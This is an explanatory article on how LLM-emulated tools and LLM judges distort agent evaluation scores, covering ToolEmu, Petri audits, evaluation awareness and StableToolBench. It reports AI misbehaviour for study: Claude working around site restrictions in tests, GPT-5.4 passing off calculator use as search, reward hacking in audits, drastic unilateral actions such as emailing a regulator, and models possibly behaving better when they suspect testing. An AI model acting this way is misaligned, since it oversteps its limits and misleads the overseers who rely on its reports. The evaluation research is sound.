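# Nondeterminism in tool environments emulated by language models, and its effect on agent evaluation

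## Emulated tools and how their errors reach an agent's score

A language model by itself produces only text. Developers let it act by connecting it to tools, which are functions that look up an account balance, send an email, edit a file or move money, for example. The model writes a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments (for example, `pay_bill` with a payee and an amount). Software around the model runs the function and adds the result, called the tool response, to the text the model reads before its next step. The model and this software together are called an agent, and the full record of one run, including all messages, calls and responses, is called a trajectory.

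Researchers measure agents by setting them tasks and scoring their trajectories. In many of these tests, a second language model, the emulator, replaces the tools. It reads each call and writes a response resembling what the real tool would have returned. The test is meant to measure the agent, not the emulator, but the agent plans its next step around the emulator's response. An emulator error can therefore make the agent fail a task it would have completed with the real tool, or hide a mistake it would have made.

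*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) uses a typical version of the loop. When the agent calls a tool, software builds a prompt from the tool's documentation and the agent's arguments. The emulator answers the prompt, the agent reads the answer as a tool response, and the cycle repeats until the agent gives its final reply or runs out of turns. Another language model, the judge, then scores the trajectory with access to the expected sequence of tools. An agent that exceeds the turn limit automatically gets a zero, so a spurious error can lead to a zero if the agent keeps retrying. The judge also checks whether the tool outputs support the agent's final answer, so an agent that accurately repeats a wrong figure from the emulator passes that check.

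The judge adds errors of its own. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) scored the same 306 trajectories from Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash in two ways. A search for matching text gave 63.4%. A program that inspected the tools, the arguments, the resulting state and the evidence behind each answer gave 5.6%. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, write the general relation as a function:

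score on task *i* in run *t* = f(task *i*, agent, environment, scorer)

An emulator affects the third term and a judge affects the fourth. When a leaderboard gives only one number per agent, readers may attribute all of it to the second term.

### Why evaluators emulate tools

Developers usually emulate tools to save engineering work. A working copy of a bank or a booking site takes time to build and covers only the scenarios its engineers thought of. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, give this as the motive for having a language model generate the feedback instead. Emulation is less certain to save running time. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCE-Bench*, found that interaction with the environment took about 34% of total evaluation time on WebArena, which runs simulated websites, and 41% on τ²-bench, where a language model plays the user.

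Emulation also lets evaluations cover the many tools that need an account, a subscription or private data before they return anything useful. The emulator in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* needs only the documentation of a tool server that follows the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models.

Safety is another reason to emulate tools, since live tools have real effects. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that Anthropic had cut live web access for its internal evaluations after Claude submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI faced the same problem when they tried to forecast an unreleased model's behaviour by having it continue past conversations. They explain in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating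 Deployment* that letting the model act on live systems could cause the harms they wanted to forecast. Rebuilding the original conditions is often infeasible too, because a coding agent's trajectory can contain hundreds of calls that depend on files and services as they were at the time.

They therefore emulated the tools and measured how convincing the emulation was by asking another model to pick the real trajectory from a pair. At first, the model mistook the emulated trajectory for the real one in 11.6% of pairs. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the emulator had the original trajectory, the matching code repository, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access. An outside evaluator who has only a tool's documentation would probably get a result closer to 11.6%.

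### One bill, several responses

Suppose an agent has to pay an electricity bill of 84 dollars from an account holding 500. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a tool call by its action, its response, and the state before and after. The state is the set of facts the environment must track, here the balance and the unpaid bill. A correct response reports exactly what changed, which in this case means that 84 dollars were paid, 416 remain and nothing is outstanding. An emulated tool's response is only text, and the state exists only in earlier messages unless the designers add a separate store.

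A malformed response has the right content in the wrong format. For example, the emulator stops halfway through a data structure, or writes "eighty-four dollars" where the agent's software expects a number. A false failure is a refusal that the real tool would not have given, such as "insufficient funds" on an account with 500 dollars in it. The agent may then retry, ask the user, try another account or give up. A false success makes the agent look better than it is, as when the agent enters a wrong account number and the emulator confirms the payment anyway.

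A contradiction between tool responses requires at least two calls. For example, an agent pays an 84-dollar electricity bill from a 500-dollar account and the balance drops to 416 dollars, but the bill still appears when the agent lists its unpaid bills. Liu and colleagues call this loss of earlier changes state drift and attribute it to the lack of persistent memory. They distinguish it from hallucination, which is a plausible but incorrect change of state, and from inconsistency within a single response, such as one that deducts 84 dollars from 500 and reports a balance of 426.

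When an emulator's responses contradict each other about whether a payment went through, the agent has no correct choice, because the evidence makes both paying again and stopping reasonable. Real tools create a similar problem when a payment succeeds but its confirmation is lost, so that a retry pays twice. Mansoor and colleagues argue that the agent can then check the stored state before retrying. An emulator without stored state has no record to check, and its next response determines retroactively whether the first payment happened.

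A confusing response from an emulated tool counts as an emulator error only if the real tool would have behaved differently. Real servers can also give confusing responses, such as reporting success while putting an error code in the body of the reply. *MCP-Persona* (2026) replays recorded calls against simulated tools and compares the outcomes. Because of such replies, it uses a language model to decide whether each call succeeded.

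In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) give a rough idea of how much each kind of fault lowers agents' scores. They planted faults in ordinary, deterministic tools and always left at least one route to the correct answer. Averaged over twelve models, agents solved 58% of the tasks in which the output format had drifted, about 33% of those in which calls failed during execution, and about 32% of those in which sources conflicted. These gaps partly reflect task difficulty, because each task received only a fault that suited it and the groups therefore contain different tasks. In a cleaner comparison, which used 200 tasks with and without the faults, five models lost roughly 35 to 50 percentage points. A short hint naming the problem recovered 25.5 to 35.5 of those points. Emulators supply no such hints, and their errors may leave no route to the correct answer.

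Errors that produce no error message may do the most damage. In a paired experiment, *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* placed one wrong but valid argument in an agent's first tool call, which raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%. When the corrupted call ran without an error message, the rate rose by 44.7 percentage points. The experiment corrupted the call rather than the response, but an agent that receives a believable wrong balance from an emulated tool has a similar problem, since it also sees no error message.

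### Where the variation comes from

An emulator asked for the same balance twice may return two different figures. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word fragment and normally draws one at random, and a setting called temperature controls how likely it is to draw less probable fragments. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable fragment, but its output can still vary. The order in which the hardware adds numbers can depend on what else the server is processing, and a tiny rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied fragments ranks first. Identical weights and inputs can also give different outputs on different inference engines, the programs that run a model. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, point out that one small divergence can change the next call or observation and spread through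 the rest of the trajectory.

An emulator reached through an API can also change between runs, because the provider can alter the model or its hidden instructions while keeping the same API name. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median category of misbehaviour, rates varied more while a single model was deployed than between successive models. Updates to the system prompt are one possible reason. Their figures concern assistants in ordinary use rather than emulators.

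The error from lost state, unlike all of these, tends to grow with the length of the run. The emulator has to reconstruct the balance from the conversation at every call, and there is more to reconstruct in a longer run.

### Noise, bias and confound

Emulator noise is the variation in responses when the same call is repeated in the same state. Emulator bias is a systematic difference between emulated and real responses. Their effects on a score separate once an evaluator averages many runs. If agent A would score μ_A with real tools, its average with emulated ones is

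average score of A = μ_A + b_A + e_A

Here e_A is random error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so that four times as many runs halve it. The term b_A is the average shift that the emulator causes, and no number of runs removes it. For two agents, the difference in average scores is

(μ_A − μ_B) + (b_A − b_B) + random error

An emulator's errors confound a comparison between two agents when they bias the agents' scores unequally. If the emulator lowers one score by five points and the other by twenty, the measured difference is off by fifteen points. Lowering both scores by ten points makes both wrong but leaves the difference between them correct.

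Random errors in an emulated tool's responses can bias an agent's score. Whether a particular payment falsely fails may be pure chance, but a false failure turns an agent's success into a failure far more often than the reverse. Averaging over a thousand runs reduces the random variation in the score but leaves it too low.

The forecasts by Williams and colleagues show how large an environment's bias can be. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would use a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, and later observed a rate of 35.2. They isolated the mismatch between test and production environments by re-running GPT-5.4 on its own past conversations, and found that it was the main source of their largest errors. They suspect a difference in the sampling pipeline more than the tools, so this result does not measure emulator bias itself. Typical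 errors were much smaller, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median factor of 1.5.

Zhu and colleagues define an uncontrolled confound as a material difference that is part of neither the candidate being compared nor the declared test conditions. Giving every agent the same emulator does not rule out such a confound, even though holding conditions equal is the standard remedy, because agents that make different numbers of calls encounter different numbers of errors.

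### What a 5% failure rate does

Suppose each call falsely fails with probability *p* = 5%. A run of *n* calls then has at least one false failure with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The last column below gives the share of runs in which at least one retry also fails, if the agent retries once after each failure.

| Calls | Runs with at least one false failure | Average number of false failures | Runs in which a retry also fails |
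|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.5% | 0.2 | 1.0% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 1.0 | 4.9% |

The calculation assumes that false failures are independent. This is probably untrue of emulators that read their own earlier responses, since one "service unavailable" makes a second more plausible. In the extreme case, where either every call in a run fails or none does, only 5% of runs are affected at either length. If failures are instead spread as evenly as possible, 20% of short runs and 100% of long runs are affected. Clustering narrows the gap between short and long runs, but it also makes retries much less useful than the last column suggests.

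Suppose that one agent pays the bill in four calls, while a more careful one makes twenty because it checks the payee, the due date, earlier payments and the balance afterwards. Both would always succeed with real tools, but with the emulator, half of the runs with at least one false failure fail. The quick agent then scores 90.7% and the careful one 67.9%. The whole gap of almost 23 points comes from the emulator, and the careful agent scores lower because its extra checks expose it to more false failures.

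*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) gives some reason to think that fewer than half of those runs would fail. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through the interface of ServiceNow, a business software platform, its successful and failed tasks had comparable rates of tool errors, so the agent usually recovered. Those errors came from a real system, though, where an agent that corrects its request gets through. In the experiment closest to the 5% example, Yang and colleagues randomly rejected 0%, 10% or 30% of one Qwen model's tool calls in a course-scheduling task. Scores fell noticeably at 10% and further at 30%, especially on longer and harder tasks. That model averaged 156 steps per task across the benchmark, so at 10% nearly every long run must have met several rejections, and the model evidently recovered from many of them. This evidence is thin because the experiment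 used only one model and a single task for each combination of length and difficulty.

Agents also respond to failure differently, so the bias varies between them even when they make the same number of calls. Tian and colleagues found that the share of trajectories in which the agent retried the same tool after its first failure ranged from 44% to 76%, depending on the model. Retrying can itself cause errors. In the mildest setting tested by Mansoor and colleagues, 5% of calls timed out, another 5% made changes that became visible only after a delay, and two other faults were rarer. In this setting, an agent told to retry without checking repeated an action in 20% of runs on one task and 32% on another, while a version that checked the state before retrying never did. Checking worked because the test environment kept a true record of the state. With an emulator that keeps no such record,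 each check is another chance for a contradiction.

In safety tests, the same errors can make an agent look safer than it is. For example, an agent might complete a fraudulent transfer in 20% of runs when no calls falsely fail, but give up at the first error. If each call has a 5% chance of falsely failing, the agent completes a four-call transfer in 16.3% of runs and a twenty-call transfer in 7.2%, so a judge that counts only completed harm underestimates the risk. Counting attempts as well helps only if the agent gets far enough to make one. If a balance lookup fails at the start, the run may not show whether the agent would have attempted the transfer.

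*Lost in the Request* (2026) documents this kind of apparent safety without an emulator. When users phrased their requests formally, the share of tasks on the WorkBench benchmark in which the agent called no tools rose from 0.4% to 12.2%. Unwanted side effects fell from 8.9% to 4.8% because the agent did less.

False failures can also have the opposite effect. Williams and colleagues remark that unexpected tool failures "often induce misalignment", so an unreliable emulator might provoke behaviour that a working tool would not. Scores also depend on how rich the environment is. In *ANCHOR* (2026), an automated audit of command-line agents, adding realistic files and internal applications raised a composite harm score from 82.1 to 85.9 and a measure of how far agents exceeded their instructions from 29.6 to 55.2. Some of that increase may reflect extra opportunities to do harm rather than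 greater realism.

These shifts matter more as audits move from finding examples of harmful behaviour to estimating how often it occurs, because a false failure wastes only one scenario in a search but changes the result of an estimate. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) notes that Petri, a tool in which one model writes both the user's messages and the tool responses, began as a way to find scenarios that elicit harmful behaviour, and that researchers have since extended it to estimate frequency.

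## Safety tests with emulated tools: ToolEmu and Petri

Ruan and colleagues pioneered the use of emulated tools in safety tests with ToolEmu in 2023. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 40 safety benchmarks, reports that GPT-4 wrote the responses of ToolEmu's 311 tools, in 36 toolkits, across 144 test cases. It also reports that emulation needed about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours for a real sandbox.

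The users in ToolEmu mean no harm, but their instructions leave something out. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants all their Bitcoin sent to the wallet address saved in a note. The agent opens the note and finds two addresses. A safe agent asks which one is right, since nobody can reverse the transfer, while a careless agent picks the first. The emulator writes the note's contents only when the agent opens it, using a description of what the instruction omits and what could go wrong. A judge model then scores the trajectory for safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 3.

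Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu flagged to be real risks. Li and colleagues wrongly call the other 31.2% the false positive rate of emulation. It is the share of flags that reviewers rejected, whereas a false positive rate is the share of harmless runs that a test flags. If ToolEmu had flagged 100 runs and missed no failures, its false positive rate would be about 9% with 400 runs in total and about 38% with 150.

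The label also blames the emulator for errors that may belong to the judge. A flag can be wrong because the emulator produced a situation that no real tool would produce, or because the judge saw danger in a harmless action. Let *a* be the share of flagged runs with realistic tool responses, and *b* the share of those runs in which the judge was right. Then

*a* × *b* = 0.688

The 31.2% could come entirely from the emulator, entirely from the judge, or from both, as it would if each were right 83% of the time. Telling these cases apart requires auditing individual trials for emulator errors and separately checking the judge's verdicts.

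### Judges that misread tool errors

A benchmark with real tools shows how much a judge can distort a safety score even when no tools are emulated. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni et al., 2025) ran agents on 356 tasks in isolated containers with a working shell, file system and browser. GPT-4.1 labelled each trajectory as safe, unsafe or a failure, where "failure" means the agent never got far enough to do harm. Two experts, who agreed with each other 94% of the time, then labelled a sample of 100 trajectories from GPT-4o.

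| Label | GPT-4.1 as judge | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 21.7% | 7.6% |
| Unsafe | 35.9% | 71.7% |
| Failure | 42.4% | 20.7% |

The judge treated login problems and tool errors as signs that the whole task had failed, even when the agent had got past them and reached the dangerous part. It also missed cases in which the agent carried out an unsafe request without agreeing to it in words. The benchmark leaves out failures when it calculates the unsafe rate. On this sample, the judge's labels give an unsafe rate of about 62% and the experts' labels about 90%.

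These mistakes hide unsafe behaviour, whereas ToolEmu's 31.2% consists of false alarms, so we cannot use the OpenAgentSafety figures to estimate how much of the 31.2% comes from ToolEmu's judge. They do suggest that emulator errors and judge errors compound, because each false error message from an emulator gives the judge another chance to dismiss a run in which the agent recovered and then did harm.

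Vijayvargiya and colleagues also wrote a script for each task that inspects the files, databases and websites after the run. Of the seven models, o3-mini had the highest unsafe rate by the judge's labels, at 72.7%, but the lowest by the scripts, at 32.3%, though four other models came within about half a point of that. GPT-5 had the highest rate by the scripts and the third lowest by the judge. The scripts catch changes that a judge overlooks, but they miss failed attempts, so an agent that fails at a harmful task looks safe. If an emulator stores no state, such a script has nothing to inspect, and the evaluator has to rely on the judge.

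### Standard and adversarial emulation

An emulator can imitate a tool on an ordinary day, or it can look for trouble. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeAgent*, built a simulator of each kind from GPT-4o, at a temperature of 0.8 to make the responses more varied. The two differ in what the model receives:

standard response = M(instruction, earlier steps, current call)

adversarial response = M(instruction, earlier steps, current call, description of the risk)

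In one example, a user asks the agent to share a manuscript from the desktop on Twitter, and the agent prints the file's contents. The standard simulator returns a sentence about joy, which is harmless to post. Given the same call, the adversarial simulator returns a boast about a 10,000-dollar payment and an insult to a colleague called Andrew, so posting the file would reveal private information and offend someone.

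Most ordinary files contain nothing dangerous, so many standard runs would test nothing. Adversarial emulation avoids that wasted effort, but it makes agents harder to compare. The simulator picks the hazard during the run, in response to what the agent has just done, so two agents may not explore the same desktop, as they would on a real computer. If one agent opens the manuscript directly, the simulator might put the insult there. If another lists the contents of the desktop first, the simulator might add a file of passwords to the list and leave the manuscript harmless.

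More runs do not remove this difference if the simulator systematically generates harder hazards for agents that behave in a certain way. For example, an agent that makes more checks gives the simulator more places to insert a hazard, though it also has more chances to notice one.

For their own comparisons, Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by generating the scenarios in advance. Each scenario consists of an instruction and a recorded series of calls and responses, and the agent under test supplies the next action. Every agent therefore faces the same hazard, and repeated attempts show how much the agent itself varies. On 50 scenarios derived from ToolEmu, GPT-4 acted safely in 28.6% when given one attempt at each, but it acted safely on all five attempts in only 8.2%. The emulator cannot have caused this drop, because its responses were fixed.

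The fixed scenarios are biased toward situations that were dangerous for another model, Qwen-turbo. Qwen-turbo took the recorded steps, and the procedure kept the ones that led up to an unsafe action. A more careful agent might never have got into some of these situations.

### Selective quitting, a recent use of ToolEmu

Bonagiri and colleagues used ToolEmu's adversarial mode to test whether agents become safer when they are allowed to quit a task. They ran 12 models on all 144 cases with each of three prompts. The baseline prompt did not mention quitting, a simple prompt allowed it, and a detailed prompt required it whenever the agent could not rule out harm or lacked the information to act safely. The detailed prompt raised the average safety score by 0.40 points on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score rose the most, from 1.01 to 2.22, and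 the model quit 72% of its tasks.

The design does little to control emulator variation. Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 served as both emulator and judge, and it was also one of the 12 agents. The setup has no second emulator or repeated runs, and the results give one score per model and prompt, without error bars. Temperature 0 reduces random variation in the response to a given call, but two agents can still face different hazards because the emulator writes new material once their calls differ.

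The results roughly indicate how far scores move for reasons other than quitting. Llama 3.3 70B never quit under the simple prompt, yet its safety score rose by 0.10 and its helpfulness score by 0.11. Those shifts could come from the emulator, the judge, or other effects of the new prompt on the agent. Claude 4 Sonnet's gain of 1.2 points is far larger, so it is unlikely to be noise. The Llama models' gains of about 0.1 are much less certain, and an average helpfulness loss of 0.03 is hard to distinguish from no change.

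Using the same emulator for all three prompts removes only some of the bias from the comparison. An agent that quits early receives fewer emulator responses, so it meets fewer planted hazards. That is partly the purpose of quitting, but the agent also meets fewer emulator errors. The safety rubric gives a run the full score of 3 when every call that the agent "successfully executed" was safe, so a run could earn a 3 because the emulator falsely rejected a reckless Bitcoin transfer. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, told their judge to count a command to delete the whole file system as unsafe even if the simulator refuses it for lack of permissions.

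### Petri

Li and colleagues classify only one of their 40 benchmarks as using emulated tools. That count understates how much safety evidence depends on emulation, because developers also audit models with Petri and report the results in the system cards they publish with new models. A researcher gives Petri a short seed instruction that describes the behaviour to test for. An auditor model turns the seed into a scenario, defines the tools, and writes the user's messages and the tool responses. The target, which is the model under test, replies, and a judge scores the finished conversation on scales from 1 to 10.

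The auditor may generate a different company, user and temptation each time it runs from the same seed, so emulator noise in the strict sense is only a small part of what can vary here.

*Audit tools of the trade* measured how much the scores depend on the auditor and on the material it receives. The researchers paired two auditors with two targets and tested three behaviours in coding tasks, with about 20 audits for each combination. The auditor received either no extra material, a real codebase as inspiration, or transcripts of the target on a related benchmark. Only the scores for reward hacking responded consistently to these changes. Reward hacking here means using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible coding task.

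| Auditor | Target | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Without extra material, changing the auditor moved a target's reward-hacking score by two to three points, while changing the target moved it by less than one. Grok 4.5 showed almost no reward hacking when GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor, but a good deal when Grok 4.5 was also the auditor. For sycophancy, which here meant supporting a bad code change under pressure from the user, the target mattered more than the auditor, and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored higher than Grok 4.5 with both auditors.

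The transcripts seem to have worked mainly by showing the auditor what to look for. Supplying only the abstract of the related benchmark produced most of the same increase. The researchers also repeated the experiment with differently worded scenarios and a library of codebases. The codebases again lowered reward hacking in three of the four pairs, but the transcripts no longer had an effect. A Petri score therefore depends on the auditor and its briefing as well as the target, and for some behaviours they influence the score more than the target does.

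### Making audits more realistic

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters for safety scores because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use, and an emulator's mistakes could raise that suspicion. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to make Petri's audits harder to recognise, and measured awareness in two ways. One was verbalised awareness, which covers remarks in which the target voices suspicion but misses any suspicion it leaves unstated.

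The other measure is the realism win rate. A separate instance of the target model compares an audit transcript with a real one and picks the more realistic of the two. The win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the audit, so audits it could not distinguish from real use would score about 50%. This measure probably overstates how well the target detects audits unprompted, because the question itself suggests that a transcript may be a test.

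Their main technique, critique refinement, is applied to every message and tool response that the auditor writes. The auditor drafts four versions. Each version goes through two rounds in which another instance of the target model criticises it and the auditor revises it. The target model then compares the results in pairs and picks the one that looks most like real use. The experiment covered 149 seeds and four targets, with Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor.

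| Target | Win rate, ordinary Petri | Win rate with refinement | Score for concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

Verbalised awareness fell for all four targets, though the change was unclear for GPT-5.5, where it was already rare. In a variant with Opus 4.7 as the auditor and 11 rounds of revision, Sonnet 4.6's average awareness score fell from 13% of the maximum to 2%. The refined audits were still recognisable, however. Their highest win rate for any target was 26%, about half of what an indistinguishable audit would achieve.

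Refinement can also make an audit stray from its purpose. The judge rated how closely each audit followed its seed on a scale from 0 to 1, and for GPT-5.5 this rating dropped from 0.88 to 0.73. Ahlqvist and colleagues repeated the comparison on the seeds that the auditor still followed closely, and the gains in realism remained.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, gave the auditor less to invent by starting from real coding sessions. They cut 100 sessions partway through and had the auditor continue each one for up to three exchanges. They ran 900 audits in all, across three scenarios and three target models. On a subset of 90, the continued sessions had a realism win rate of 0.42, compared with 0.43 for the real sessions they came from and 0.29 for Petri audits built from scratch. These figures are not comparable with those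 of Ahlqvist and colleagues, because Lim and Neo used a different judge and different real transcripts.

Greater realism had a drawback here too. One scenario was meant to tempt the agent with a colleague's login details, but in several audits the agent never ran a command that would have revealed them, and the auditor did not push it to. The judge found misuse in only 1% to 6% of audits, depending on the model. Only some of the remaining runs show restraint, because in others the agent never saw the login details.

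### From implausible output to changed behaviour

Emulator errors could affect a safety score if an implausible tool output leads the agent to conclude that it is in a test and behave differently. Some evidence suggests that tool outputs can raise such suspicion. In one of Lim and Neo's audits, Kimi K3 remarked that a hash, an identifying string that the auditor had made up, looked like a "fake mocked value". But only five of the 900 audits contained a sign of uncertainty about whether the situation was real, and none contained an outright statement that it was a test. One of the 100 unaltered real sessions contained a similar sign of uncertainty.

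Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran the target inside real coding software, such as Claude Code, so that its system prompt and tool definitions matched real use. On 24 coding scenarios, Sonnet 4.6's realism win rate rose from 9% to 21%, but verbalised awareness stayed roughly flat. Verbalised awareness fell when they also refined what the auditor wrote, dropping from 0.31 to 0.01 for Opus 4.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. It therefore seems to depend more on the auditor's messages and tool responses than on the surrounding software.

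In the other experiment, the auditor received the opening message of a real coding session and recreated the rest. The task was therefore real, and any remaining difference had to come from how the auditor continued the session. On Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither technique on its own brought the win rate up to 20%. The emulated environment was evidently recognisable even when the task was real. But the auditor wrote the later user messages as well as the tool responses, and the experiment did not separate their effects.

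There is weaker evidence that suspicion changes how agents behave. If suspicion makes them behave better, more realistic audits should reveal more misconduct. Ahlqvist and colleagues found this for three of their four targets, and they suggest that evaluation awareness may have hidden some of Sonnet 4.6's misconduct in the original audits. Their own analysis supports another explanation, which is that the targets faced different situations because refinement made the audits less blunt, more gradual and longer. Much of GPT-5.5's original score came from drastic actions, such as emailing a regulator, which it took when it had documented proof of wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and no human to turn to. The refined audits never produced that combination, and its score fell.

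Other results are the opposite of what the suspicion theory predicts. In *Audit tools of the trade*, the codebase clearly raised the realism ratings for reward hacking only in the two pairs with Grok 4.5 as the auditor, the same two pairs in which it lowered reward hacking. The researchers suggest that agents may take fewer shortcuts when a task looks real, or that the codebase may have limited the auditor's creativity. The awareness scores could not settle the question, because nearly all of them were already at the bottom of the scale. Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite Gram, a similar audit of Google's Gemini agents, in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges towards misbehaviour brought measured sabotage close to zero.

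These experiments measured realism, voiced suspicion and behaviour, but none varied only the tool responses, or varied suspicion while keeping the situation the same. A cleaner test would be to stop a recorded run at one tool response and write two versions of that response with the same facts, adding an obviously fake detail to one. Continuing the run many times from each version would show whether the detail raises suspicion and whether it changes the agent's next action. A change in behaviour would still not prove that suspicion caused it, because an agent that sees a nonsensical hash may conclude that the tool is broken and stop.

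### Whether safety benchmarks rank agents alike

If safety benchmarks agreed on which agents are safest, an evaluator could worry less about the flaws of any one environment. Li and colleagues tested whether they agree, using 12 models and four benchmarks. AgentHarm measures compliance with harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. ODCV-Bench measures whether agents break rules to meet a performance target.

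The rankings did not agree. Kendall's W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Four unrelated rankings would give 0.25 on average, so the observed agreement was slightly worse than chance. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate of rule-breaking on ODCV-Bench, at 12%, but on AgentDojo every attack on it succeeded.

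One of the four benchmarks, InjecAgent, contributed almost nothing to this result because ten of the 11 models scored exactly zero on it. The disagreement among the other three is also weak evidence about emulation, since none of the four benchmarks uses a language model to write the tool responses, and they test different risks. For example, an agent can reliably refuse harmful requests and still be easy to trick with a hidden instruction. Rankings were much more stable when Li and colleagues kept the risk and the method the same and changed only the setting. Across AgentDojo's banking, Slack, travel and office tasks, the rank correlations between pairs of settings ranged from 0.76 to 0.92.

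The same caution applies to their argument that less realistic environments make agents look safer. They contrast a failure rate of 23.9% in ToolEmu with unsafe rates of 50% to 86% for harmless requests in OpenAgentSafety. The ToolEmu figure is for the safest agent in a 2023 study, while the OpenAgentSafety range covers several later models on different tasks and excludes runs that never reached the dangerous point. The gap could be large even if ToolEmu's emulator were perfect. An evaluator would have to run the same agents on the same cases with real and emulated tools to measure how much of the gap comes from the emulator.

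## StableToolBench: a cache backed by a simulated server

ToolEmu and Petri rely on a language model for every tool response. ToolBench, which *ToolLLM* (2023) introduced, has agents call real online services instead. According to *ToolGate* (2026), ToolBench covers 16,464 APIs (interfaces through which one program calls another) in 49 categories, including weather, maps and shopping. All come from the online marketplace RapidAPI.

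Outside companies run these services and can change or withdraw them at any time, so a ToolBench score depends partly on when the test is run. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) was the first detailed study of this problem. It introduced a server that stores past tool responses and uses an emulator when a tool no longer works.

### Missing tools and an unstable judge

When Guo and colleagues reran part of ToolBench months after its release, all four agents they tested scored lower than the published results, but by very different amounts. ToolLLaMA, a model trained on ToolBench data, fell from 57.0% of tasks passed to 34.0%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, using the same search method, fell only from 54.5% to 53.2%, which moved it from slightly behind ToolLLaMA to far ahead.

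The project's code page, THUNLP-MT's *StableToolBench* (2024), reports that the team later found problems in the code that ran ToolLLaMA. Correcting them raised the model's average on the new benchmark from 46.6% to 54.6%. If the earlier comparison used the same code, these problems, rather than the tools, caused part of ToolLLaMA's drop.

To find out how many tools still worked, Guo and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write a call to each API. Of these calls, 44.4% succeeded, 49.2% were counted as failing because the API was "unavailable", and 6.4% failed because they lacked authorisation. The 49.2% figure overstates how many services had disappeared, because more than half of the "unavailable" APIs (4,247 of 8,095) failed through errors in how ToolBench had processed their documentation. If those 4,247 calls had worked, the success rate would have been about 70%. Guo and colleagues fixed these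 errors in their own benchmark.

*Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) reports similar trouble. ToolBench's server was temporarily offline, so the team switched to its own RapidAPI accounts, which allowed only five calls a month to some APIs. The team thought that changes in the real APIs had probably made some tasks unsolvable.

ToolBench's scoring rule made these failures hard to see, because a broken tool could raise an agent's score. If the judge, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, decided that a task was unsolvable, the agent passed regardless of its answer. *ToolLLM* also describes passing an agent that tried all the APIs extensively and received nothing helpful.

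Guo and colleagues showed how much this rule mattered by running GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same 200 tasks with two search methods, three times each. The agent follows a single line of steps with chain of thought, while depth-first search lets it back out of a failed step and try another.

| Average of three runs | Chain of thought | Depth-first search |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the judge called unsolvable | 31 | 60 |
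| Answers the judge called solved | 18 | 20 |
| Pass rate | 34.0% | 50.7% |

Depth-first search seems to lead by almost 17 percentage points, but it produced only one or two more solved answers. Most of the gap comes from the judge calling about 30 more tasks unsolvable, even though the tasks were identical.

StableToolBench removes this source of variation by fixing the list of tasks in advance. Three language models voted on whether each of ToolBench's 1,100 test tasks was solvable, and the benchmark kept the 765 judged solvable. It also replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge of the answers.

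### How the server answers a call

The server takes the following steps each time an agent calls a tool:

1. It looks in the cache for a stored response to the same call. The cache key consists of the tool's category, the tool, the API name and the arguments. On a cache hit, the server returns the stored response and stops.
2. On a cache miss, it calls the real API and returns the response if the call succeeds.
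3. If the real API fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a response. Its prompt contains the API's documentation and up to five real calls from the cache as examples.
4. The server saves the new response, whether real or emulated, so that the next identical call is a cache hit.

Because the arguments are part of the cache key, weather requests for "London" and "London, UK" are different calls. The second could miss the cache even if the first is in it, and the two responses could contradict each other.

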